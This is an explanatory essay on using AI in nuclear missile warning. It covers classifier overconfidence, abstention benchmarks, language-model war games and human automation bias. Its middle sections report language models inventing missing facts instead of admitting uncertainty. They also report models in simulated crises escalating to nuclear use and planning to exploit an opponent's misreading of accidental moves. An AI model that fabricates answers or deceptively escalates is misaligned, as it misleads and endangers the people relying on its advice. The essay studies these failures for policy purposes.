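An *out-of-distribution input* is one unlike the data a model was trained on. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a targeting model that learned from vehicles in forests and misidentifies vehicles in deserts. According to the paper, differences that a person would expect to be irrelevant can sharply reduce performance, and such failures are hard to detect.

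A classifier can be confident about such an input because of the way it calculates probabilities. It typically computes a score z for each class it knows, and converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

P(class i) = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

Here exp(z) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. The probabilities of the n known classes always add up to one, so no probability is left for an object outside them. The following table uses invented scores for a classifier with three known classes.

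| Input | Missile score | Satellite score | Aircraft score | Probability of a missile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A typical missile | 4 | 1 | 0 | 94% |
| An unknown object with low scores | −6 | −9 | −10 | 94% |
| An unknown object with high scores | 8 | 2 | 0 | 99.7% |

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The unknown object has low scores for every class, but its "missile" score exceeds the others by as much as a real missile's does, so the classifier gives both the same probability of being a missile. The warning computer whose model left out the Moon made the same error with Bayes' rule when it divided all the probability between missiles and satellites.

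In 2015 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune generated images that looked like static or abstract patterns to people, but that a leading classifier identified as familiar objects with more than 99 percent confidence. In 2019 Matthias Hein and colleagues proved that for a common type of neural network, confidence approaches 100 percent as an input moves further from the training data in almost any direction. This happens because the differences between the network's scores for each class eventually grow in proportion to the distance.

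Engineers can add a class for unknown objects, but they have to train it on examples, and it may not cover objects unlike them. Uber's software in Tempe had the label "other", and it still classified a woman pushing a bicycle as a vehicle several times.

### Equal in tests and different in use

Even when the classes are complete, the training data may not determine which features a model relies on. Suppose every missile in a data set is fast and comes from the north, and every harmless object is slow and comes from another direction. A model that relies on speed and a model that relies on direction will both score 100 percent. If a submarine fires a fast missile from the south, the model that relies on speed will detect it, but the model that relies on direction will miss it.

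*Underspecification* occurs when many models fit the training and test data equally well but behave differently in other conditions. A team at Google led by Alexander D'Amour demonstrated it in 2020 by training image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used to start the training. The classifiers scored nearly the same on the standard test, but their scores varied much more on images the team had distorted, for example by pixelating them. The team found similar variation among models that detected eye disease when it tested them on images from a type of camera not used for the training data.

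A test score cannot show which of these models will work in the field. Engineers can compare them on unusual inputs, but they have to think of the right ones. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that repeatedly adjusting a model can make this problem worse. A weapon's developers might train it on many climates but test and tune it only in temperate Europe. The weapon could then fail in the tropics, even though its training data included them.

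### Why no detector recognises every unfamiliar input

Engineers can also build a separate detector that flags unfamiliar inputs before the system acts on them. One method trains a model to estimate how probable each input is and flags the improbable ones. In 2018 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues reported that this method can fail. Models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers, which were not in their training data, than to new photographs of animals and vehicles.

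Better models can avoid particular failures, but no detector can catch every possible new cause. A detector has to accept most familiar inputs, or it would give constant false alarms. If a new cause produces only inputs that the detector accepts, the detector will miss it every time, and such a cause is possible wherever engineers draw the line between accepted and flagged inputs. For this reason, Lily Zhang, Mark Goldstein and Rajesh Ranganath argued in 2021 that no method can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about what the unfamiliar inputs will be like. In 2022 Zhen Fang and colleagues proved that detection cannot be learned in some general settings, including ones where familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. They also worked out conditions under which it can be learned.

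If the Moon's echoes looked exactly like echoes from nearer missiles, no detector could have flagged them without a new measurement, such as the one the engineers got by changing the radar's frequency.

Detectors can still be useful despite these results. Many unfamiliar inputs do look strange, and a detector that catches half of them may prevent accidents. But when a detector flags nothing, the system's world model may still not cover the situation.

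### Whether language models have the missing common sense

Smith and Borning wrote in the 1980s, when computers had almost no common sense. Large language models, trained on enormous collections of text, now answer everyday questions about nearly any subject. This raises the hope that a language model could fill the gaps in an automated response system's world model.

It is reasonable to hope that language models can supply general knowledge that a threat-response system lacks. A current model can explain that the Moon reflects radar. If engineers asked one to list harmless objects that might resemble a missile, they would probably get a longer list than their own. The list would almost certainly include the Moon, but that would be weak evidence of foresight, because people have been writing about the false alarm it caused in 1960 for decades. A fairer test would use a cause of false alarms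 that nobody has yet described.

A language model's training data ends on a certain date, so it doesn't include current facts such as where a head of government is tonight. The model can search the news or receive a data feed, but a report may be wrong, as several were during the Suez crisis, or fail to arrive, as Norway's 1994 letter did.

Even with a perfect news feed, the system would have to look for the right fact. Slemon asked where Khrushchev was even though nothing on the display mentioned him. A language model would have to detect that its information was insufficient, then either find the missing fact or avoid giving a definite answer.

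### Tests with a missing fact

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested how often language models refrain from answering when they should. In one example, an owner asks how much of a drug to give a dog when the prescription is 5 milligrams per kilogram, but doesn't state the dog's weight. A good response would ask for the weight or point out that it is missing. The paper calls either response an abstention.

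The researchers assembled 20 data sets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some lack necessary context, while others contain a false premise, depend on personal opinion or have no known answer. The researchers made some of the questions by deleting everything before the final question in standard mathematics and science problems. They also kept the original versions, so that a model could not do well by abstaining every time.

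The researchers tested 20 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. They mainly measured the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. This ranged from nearly all, for a set of questions with no known answer, to almost none, for a set called MediQ that is based on medical interviews. Model size made little difference, with the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 doing about equally well on average.

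The most surprising result came from comparing two reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before they answer, with the ordinary models they were made from. Reasoning training improved accuracy on answerable questions but lowered abstention by an average of 24 percent, even in mathematics and science. The reasoning models often invented the missing information. When the researchers let one of them reason at greater length, up to 4,096 tokens (units of text about the length of a short word), it answered more questions correctly, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. For o1, more reasoning had mixed effects.

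Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training rewards are responsible. Suppose a correct answer scores one point and anything else scores zero. A guess with a 5 percent chance of being right then averages 0.05 points, and "I don't know" scores zero, so training favours the guess. If a wrong answer lost c points, guessing would average more than "I don't know" only if the chance of being right exceeded c / (1 + c), which is 80 percent for a penalty of 4 points.

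Another language model judged which responses counted as abstentions, and it agreed with human judges on 88 percent of a sample. Errors at this rate could distort small differences between models, but they are less likely to explain a large drop on every data set, unless the judge was worse at recognising abstentions by reasoning models.

Later work suggests that models often detect that information is missing and answer anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues had already found more signs of uncertainty in models' written reasoning than in their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to act on the distinction. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) therefore scores whether a model detects missing information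 separately from whether it declines to answer.

Newer tests also vary the kind of gap. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) introduces 274 problems with missing or contradictory premises. A model can ask for the information, give an answer that depends on a stated condition, or abstain. Several models did fairly well when a number was missing, but subtler changes, such as a disrupted qualifying phrase, remained difficult. No model was strong in all six categories. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) pairs solvable language puzzles with versions made unsolvable by deleting a single example.

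Different training may improve abstention. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models abstain better when their training rewards efficient reasoning. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) also treats abstention as a trainable skill, and measures it with AbstentionBench. Kirichenko and colleagues found that even a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's question, increased abstention without making the models much more likely to refuse answerable questions. The 2025 results are therefore evidence about those models and their training, and do not establish a permanent limit.

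But these tests are easier than Slemon's problem in one respect. The phrase "per kilogram" makes it fairly obvious that a weight is needed, whereas nothing in a radar report suggests checking a politician's travel plans. A model could score perfectly on AbstentionBench and still not consider where Khrushchev was. Abstaining is also much riskier for a missile warning system, where it could mean missing an attack, than for a model answering a pet owner.

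### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Other researchers have given language models incomplete information about an imaginary crisis and studied what they recommended. In an early study published in 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight invented countries while another model described the consequences of their actions. According to Fujimoto and Benz's summary, all five models tended to escalate at first, sometimes suddenly, and most took violent or nuclear action on rare occasions. Those models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now several generations old.

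In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used newer models in a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash took the roles of leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

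At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and at least one reached the level of strategic nuclear threats in 76 percent. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases an accident rule replaced GPT-5.2's choice with a more extreme one. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in all its games with a deadline. Payne cautions that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other details.

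The accident rule, which changed a move in 86 percent of the games, created a gap in situational context. Only the player whose move had changed knew that it was an accident, while the opponent saw a deliberate escalation. In several games, the player that knew planned to exploit the misunderstanding. Payne also found a pattern similar to the one in the abstention tests. Before one surprise nuclear attack, Gemini wrote that its opponent's empty threats might conceal a real strike, then predicted that no strike would come.

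The game's rules rewarded escalation. The player that took the more extreme action gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. In some scenarios, the leader was also told that the opportunity might not come again. The 95 percent figure describes play under these conditions and can't be used to estimate how often a model would recommend using nuclear weapons to a government.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked simpler questions on a much larger scale in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. The team, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country the model was advising and sometimes added sentences about a threat to that country's survival. Eight models answered each version five times, with the options in random order.

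| | Payne | Jensen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 3 | 8 |
| Format | 21 games between two players | 380,560 multiple-choice responses |
| Nuclear use | In 95% of games | In less than 2% of each model's escalation responses |
| Nuclear threats | Strategic threats in 76% of games | In 8% to 22% of escalation responses, depending on the model |

Part of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. In Payne's study, the two players together made about 31 choices in an average game. If each choice had an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, about 47 percent of games that long would include nuclear use. The rules, the scenarios and the interaction between players probably account for much of the rest. Both studies used GPT-5.2, so its contrasting results can't be due to a change of model.

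The models in the larger study also gave inconsistent answers. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and on 24 percent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers who asked the same question might therefore get different advice, with only one seeing a nuclear threat recommended. A majority vote over several runs would make the advice steadier, but the runs would all share the model's omissions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on these questions and also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its responses.

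The country being advised affected the models' choices more than the added sentences did. On average, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of responses when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this gap a bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and some of the gap may be appropriate.

Neither study compared the models with people in the same situations. Max Lamparth and colleagues did so in a 2024 war game about a conflict between the United States and China, without nuclear options, and found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts. None of these simulations shows what would happen if a model advised a real government, whose officials could question the advice, consult allies or order more reconnaissance. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their multiple-choice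 format did not let the models request more information.

### What officials say about AI in missile warning

Public statements from 2025 and 2026 give few details about how the United States uses AI in missile warning. Space Systems Command, which buys equipment for the US Space Force, describes a tool that would help a missile warning unit instantly identify the type of missile it is tracking. The command offers this as an example of what specialised AI could do, not as a system already in service. SpaceWar, a military space news site, reports that US Space Command adopted its first AI strategy in 2025 and began applying it to areas including command and control and awareness of the battlespace.

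Strategic Command is responsible for American nuclear forces. Its future commander listed nuclear command, control and communications among its duties in his answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*. According to The Washington Times (2026), Correll told a House subcommittee in March that AI was one of several technologies changing the character of war. The remark was about warfare in general and doesn't show what his own command uses.

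The Pentagon's longer-term plans would connect AI to nuclear command. Fujimoto and Benz describe its 2022 strategy for linking sensors and commanders across the armed forces, which relies on AI to organise and analyse incoming information. One of the strategy's five priorities is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications. AI will therefore probably influence some of the information that reaches nuclear commanders, but this doesn't establish that a learned model will decide whether an attack is under way. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

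### Plenty of false alarms and no attacks

The case for AI in missile warning is that it could reduce false alarms and give officers more time. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green argued in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that automation had made airliners and nuclear power stations safer and could help warning officers identify threats faster in a complex environment. Lockheed Martin claims in *From Earth to Orbit* that AI processes satellite data in seconds and helps operators distinguish regular activity from events that need immediate attention. The company sells such systems, so its claim needs independent confirmation.

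Learning should work best for harmless events that recur. Each harmless event that American officers discussed in their routine missile display conferences, for instance, could have become a training example. A model trained on several years of satellite images might have learned how sunlit clouds look at a grazing angle, and could have helped prevent the Soviet alarm of 1983.

Rare causes of false alarms are much harder to learn. Suppose there are ten such causes, each of which occurs once in 20 years on average, and engineers have ten years of records. The chance that a particular cause never appears in the records is e⁻⁰·⁵, or about 61 percent, so about six of the ten will probably be missing.

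There are no real examples of a large nuclear missile attack. Engineers can simulate one, but the simulation will contain only what they thought to include, which was Smith's objection to simulation. They also can't train a model just to be right as often as possible. If one record in a million showed an attack, a model that always reported "no attack" would be right 99.9999 percent of the time. To prevent this, engineers have to penalize a miss much more than a false alarm and choose how much more.

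In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues thought deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, was too immature to use in nuclear operations without human control. One of their reasons was that an adversary could design data to cause such a network to make a confident mistake. They expected cautious government agencies to adopt deep learning slowly, but thought a country might accept more risk from automation if it feared losing its ability to retaliate.

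The case for AI is stronger for some tasks than others. Armed forces and space agencies have launched thousands of rockets, so engineers have real data to train a model to identify a rocket's type. They have no comparable data to train it to recognize whether a launch is part of an attack. Even the type can be misidentified when a rocket is new. A classifier trained on Tridents and the smaller Norwegian rockets, with no class for the research rocket launched in 1995, might have called it a Trident with 99 percent confidence.

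## What human judgement adds and when it fails

A person can improve on an automated judgement only by contributing something the system lacks. An officer who sees only "Trident, 99 percent" on a screen can't tell whether the classifier has a class for research rockets. If it has none and labels a research rocket a Trident, the officer's approval puts a human in the loop but doesn't correct the mistake.

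### What a person needs

To correct an incomplete world model, a person needs information the system lacks, time to use it, the competence to interpret it and the authority to act on it. They must also think to look for that information, even though the system's display shapes the questions they ask. For example, a screen full of missile counts leads people to ask about missiles, not about politicians' travel plans.

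| Condition | Someone who had it | Someone who lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| Information the system lacks | SAC's officers in June 1980 had direct lines from the sensors | The Patriot crew in Kuwait in 2003 did not know that a Tornado was flying home past them |
| Time | NORAD's staff in 1960 could wait for impact predictions | Cruise's remote operators connected after the car had begun to pull over |
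| Competence | Petrov knew the weaknesses of Oko's software | Lion Air's pilots had not learned from Boeing that MCAS existed |
| Authority | A driver can override an emergency brake | The A320 crew at Warsaw could not unlock their spoilers |
| Freedom from the system's framing | Slemon, by one account, asked where Khrushchev was | The Pentagon's duty officer in June 1980 had no checklist entry for a display he distrusted |

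If any one of these five conditions is missing, a person may be unable to correct the system. If each condition held in 80 percent of cases, independently of the others, all five would hold in only about 33 percent of cases.

The value of an approval as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio of an approval = P(approval | real threat) / P(approval | false alarm)

Once an alarm has sounded, the value of human approval depends on the probability that the person approves a response to a real threat, divided by the probability that they approve a response to a false alarm. If the person can see only the alarm, real threats and false alarms look identical, so the two probabilities are equal and their ratio is 1. An approved response is then exactly as likely to be a mistake as one made without human review. This holds even for a cautious officer who refuses half of all alarms,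 because the refusals stop responses to real and false alarms in equal proportion. An officer with a separate source of information who approves 95 percent of real alarms and 10 percent of false ones does much better, since each approval multiplies the odds that the threat is real by 9.5.

Even uninformed approval makes somebody answerable for the decision, and the delay it causes may allow new evidence to arrive. But a timer would provide the same delay, and the evidence helps only if somebody examines it.

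### Students with an imperfect aid

People who have better information than an automated system often fail to use it. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated cue without checking it against other evidence, leads people to follow wrong instructions (errors of commission) and to miss problems the system did not report (errors of omission).

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in an experiment published in 1999, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. Eighty students used a basic flight simulator, keeping a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while they watched four gauges and reported waypoints on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Of the 100 events over eight sessions, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six. The students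 knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41 percent, while those without it missed 3 percent of the same events. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, or 65 percent, although the correct information was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

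Yet students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. That would be a good reason to install it in most jobs, but in a missile warning system the few cases in which the aid is wrong may matter more than all the others, and those are the cases in which students did worse with it.

Students who felt the aid relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds, which may help explain the result. Blind faith does not explain it, because the students thought the aid was about 82 percent reliable when the true figure was 94 percent.

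In a second experiment, Skitka tested remedies on 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. A second crew member made no difference to either kind of error, and neither did telling people that they must verify the aid's instructions or adding the word "Verify" to each one. Explaining automation bias to the students beforehand reduced errors of commission from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but had no effect on errors of omission.

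Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning display showed a false message that an engine was on fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway, then wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

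### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Newer experiments use military tasks. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person saw ten pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds per picture to decide whether the aircraft was friendly or hostile. A supposed teammate, described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then usually gave an opinion, and the person could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

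People who knew least about AI changed their answers about 20 percent of the time after receiving AI advice. The figure was 25 percent among people with a moderate background in AI and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are overconfident.

The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it may seem, because it counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. The participants also got only 53 percent of the practice pictures right, when guessing would have scored 50, so they had good reason to take advice. The results at the top of the scale come from few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

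*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the earlier sample of similar age and education, using the same test. On the easier pictures, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials, against 9.0 percent for the public. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When the researchers considered only wrong advice and adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI, they estimated rates of 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

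The cadets also responded to how the adviser was described. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when told that the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when told that testing was still under way, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. The description did not help predict accuracy in this experiment, because advisers described as well tested were wrong as often as the others, but it should help in real service.

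Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, but they can't prove it. The cadets had volunteered, were much better at the task to begin with, and took the test three years after the public did.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, a sign of *algorithm aversion* (the tendency to distrust automated advice that deserves trust). This figure is probably far too high. The 516 trials counted for the cadets are close to the number of easier pictures on which they would have received any AI advice, right or wrong (236 × 5 × 4/9, or about 524). The 45 percent therefore seems to include trials in which people kept their first answer because it was right and the AI agreed with it.

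### When two judges are worse than one

A person and a machine together may do worse than either alone if the person follows the machine's bad advice and rejects its good advice. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, the combinations performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two partners alone (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combining them improved results where people alone outperformed the AI, but worsened results where the AI alone was better.

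A short calculation shows why overruling a good system is so difficult. Suppose the system is wrong in a share e of cases, and a person who can overrule it corrects a share c of its wrong answers but spoils a share s of its right ones. The number of errors falls only if

ec > (1 − e)s

If the system is wrong once in 100 cases and the person corrects half of those errors, the person must change fewer than about one in 200 right answers to wrong ones to lower the overall error rate. Someone who does this to one right answer in 50 raises the error rate from 1 percent to about 2.5 percent. The better the system, the more selective the person has to be, which requires knowing something about the individual case. This calculation counts all errors equally, so it isn't enough to decide how to respond to a missile alarm, where a miss and a false alarm have very different consequences.

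Alberdi and colleagues (2009) object to the word "over-reliance", which they think misrepresents the causes of these errors and leads organisations to favour training that addresses only some of them. The objection is fair when an aid has a long record of success, since a person with many duties can't recheck everything. It applies less well to Skitka's students, who had infallible gauges in front of them. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people make more of these errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Improving a warning system may therefore make its operators less likely to notice its remaining mistakes.

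### From the laboratory to the command post

Automation bias could be stronger or weaker in a command post than in these experiments, because the conditions differ. The students and survey participants had nothing at stake. Their tasks also had answers they could check, while an officer facing a missile alarm has no infallible gauge to consult. In the aircraft surveys, the advice was wrong about half the time, whereas almost every missile alarm is false and officers have years of practice in rejecting them.

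In June 1980, officers checked the missile counts on their screens against separate sensor data and rejected the counts, the opposite of what Skitka's results would lead us to expect. The pilots who received the false fire message also had other indicators, but they acted before looking at them.

Experiments on individuals also miss the influence of the organisation. As Kahn and colleagues point out, if soldiers are under standing orders to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting error comes from the orders and not from anyone's automation bias. The laboratory results are most useful as a warning about remedies. Telling people to verify and giving them a partner did not work on a simple screen with perfect gauges, so a military needs evidence before assuming that these measures will work in a bunker.

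### Vincennes, 1988: a climbing airliner

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system, which combines radar tracking with missile control, recorded the aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civil transponder code. But minutes before firing, the crew began to describe it as an Iranian F-14 fighter, and then as descending towards them.

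The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructed the mistake from those recordings. The Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian boats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran also used for fighters. An operator picked up a military code associated with F-14s. The investigators thought the code came from an aircraft on the ground, because the operator had left his equipment pointed at the airport while the airliner flew away. He also checked a timetable of civil flights but failed to find Flight 655, which had left 27 minutes late.

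After that, the crew interpreted new information to fit the idea of an attack. Shortly before the captain fired, an officer reported the aircraft descending through about 7,800 feet at around 450 knots. The recordings showed it above 11,000 feet and still climbing, at less than 400 knots. The investigators called this "scenario fulfillment", an unconscious distortion of data to match expectations. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of the supposed threat.

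The displays made the error easier to make. The large screens did not show altitude, so an operator had to read successive figures from a small display and work out whether they were rising. Later analysts have suggested that the crew member may have correctly reported the altitude of the wrong aircraft. The ship's computers had changed the airliner's track number, and the old number had passed to an American aircraft that was descending far away, so anyone who entered the old number would have seen that aircraft's altitude.

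Kahn and colleagues present the case as algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output. The investigation supports the narrower claim that Aegis correctly recorded the aircraft's movements and code. The system did not assess the pilot's intent, so the case can't show that an automatic system would have held fire. An automatic rule that treated any unidentified aircraft approaching from Bandar Abbas as hostile might have killed the same people.

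The crew had the authority to hold fire and data that pointed to an airliner. But context that Aegis lacked, including the gun battle and intelligence warnings about F-14s, misled them. They were not bound by the system's framing, but this did not protect them because they had formed the false picture themselves. The captain of the Sides, a nearby American frigate, tracked the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat.

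### Überlingen, 2002: two plans that would each have worked

Over Überlingen in southern Germany, the crew of a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 followed a person's instruction instead of a machine's. On the night of 1 July 2002, the Tupolev and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were both flying at 36,000 feet on crossing courses. Each carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that measures the distance and altitude of nearby aircraft through their transponders. When two TCAS units detect a conflict, they exchange signals so that one instructs its crew to climb and the other instructs its crew to descend.

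Germany's accident investigators found that a controller in Zurich was working alone at two screens. Maintenance had disabled his main telephone lines and the visual collision warning on his display, so controllers in Germany could not call to warn him and he noticed the danger late.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
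| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew radios that it is making a TCAS descent |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide, killing all 71 people on board |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The commander answered that the controller was guiding them down, and they continued to descend. The Boeing's crew followed their own TCAS instruction to descend.

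Either plan would have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed it. Under the controller's plan, the Tupolev would have passed below the Boeing, which would have stayed level. Under the TCAS plan, the Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended. The aircraft collided because the Tupolev crew followed the controller and the Boeing crew followed TCAS. The controller could not see what TCAS had advised, and TCAS had no way to receive his instruction. The design of TCAS depended on the domain assumption that neither crew would move against its advice.

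The Tupolev's crew had no clear rule to follow. The investigators found that the international, national and manufacturers' instructions on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's own manual ranked the controller's instructions above TCAS, which it described as an additional aid. A conflict between a controller and TCAS had already nearly caused a collision in January 2001, when a Japan Airlines 747 obeyed a controller's mistaken instruction to descend while its TCAS called for a climb. The captain avoided another of the airline's jets only by diving when he saw it.

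### When a person should not override

In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, made explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction at once, even if a controller has said otherwise. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Controllers must stop directing an aircraft once its pilot reports a TCAS instruction. The pilot may disregard TCAS only if following it would endanger the aircraft, for instance when a stall or ground-proximity warning sounds.

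The exception fits the five conditions. A stall warning gives pilots information that TCAS lacks, and they can recognise it in time. TCAS also lacks the controller's instruction, but the pilot has no time to find out whether that instruction rests on better data, and the other crew is already acting on the assumption that everyone will follow TCAS.

Engineers also made the software less dependent on the assumption that both aircraft will follow its instructions. A later version, which European regulators made compulsory by December 2015, is better at detecting when one aircraft is not following its instruction and reversing the advice to the other.

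Outside aviation, the same reasoning suggests that a person should leave the system alone if several parties depend on its coordinated advice, it has proved more reliable than people at the task, and the person has no relevant information about the case that the system lacks. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* cites research finding that full automation is often best for rigid tasks where the system is unlikely to fail, but not for decisions in changing environments with many outside influences. Avoiding another aircraft in the next 30 seconds is close to a rigid task, but judging whether a government has started a war is not. An unnecessary climb of a few hundred feet also does far less harm than an unnecessary missile launch.

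### What governments have promised about nuclear weapons

Most public commitments on automation and nuclear weapons promise human control, but they differ over which part of the process it must cover.

| Commitment | What people must control | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and carrying out the President's decision | Policy |
| US defence act, December 2024 | Execution of the President's decision | Statement of policy in law |
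| US–Chinese statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political promise |
| UN General Assembly resolution, December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Recommendation |

The word "informing" makes the 2022 American policy broader than its other words might suggest, because missile warning informs the President's decision. France and Britain have made the same promise. The 2024 statute concentrates on what happens after the decision. It declares that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a presidential decision, or the checks that confirm an order is genuine.

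The US–Chinese statement covers only the final decision. As long as a leader made that decision, both governments could comply with the statement while software detected an attack, assessed it and recommended a response, with no officer in Petrov's position.

The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) went further and demanded human control and oversight of the entire command, control and communications system. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies on how they would do this. According to the United Nations, 118 states voted in favour, 9 voted against and 44 abstained. Those against included the United States, Russia, France, Britain, Israel and North Korea. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, notes that every nuclear-armed state opposed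 the resolution or abstained, so China, India and Pakistan must have abstained.

The United States, France and the United Kingdom had already promised human control on their own terms, so a vote against the resolution was not necessarily a vote for automated launch. The American delegation told the UN that a companion resolution on military AI risked leading to a global governance regime, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. India endorsed the principle of human control in a UN debate on 19 October 2026. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports that its delegate said humans should take the decision to use nuclear weapons. His wording, like that of the US–Chinese statement, covers the decision but not the warning that prompts it.

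### Rules for other weapons and for civil systems

The Pentagon's main rule for other weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop. Its categories of weapon depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting targets (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The US government explained in a 2018 paper that the appropriate level varies with the situation, and that judgement can mean deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon instead of controlling it by hand.

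The directive's wording may already have changed. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. A week later, Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary how he would protect soldiers if the revision shortened testing or limited the use of human judgement. The Senate Armed Services Committee took the opposite approach in June. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the committee's draft defence act for 2027 would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. The draft too would leave "appropriate" undefined.

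Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that labels such as "human-in-the-loop" don't describe how weapons behave. For example, a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target) may need a person's authorisation in one mode and attack by itself in another. They would base oversight on what the AI contributes to the use of force, including when it only advises a commander who makes the final decision.

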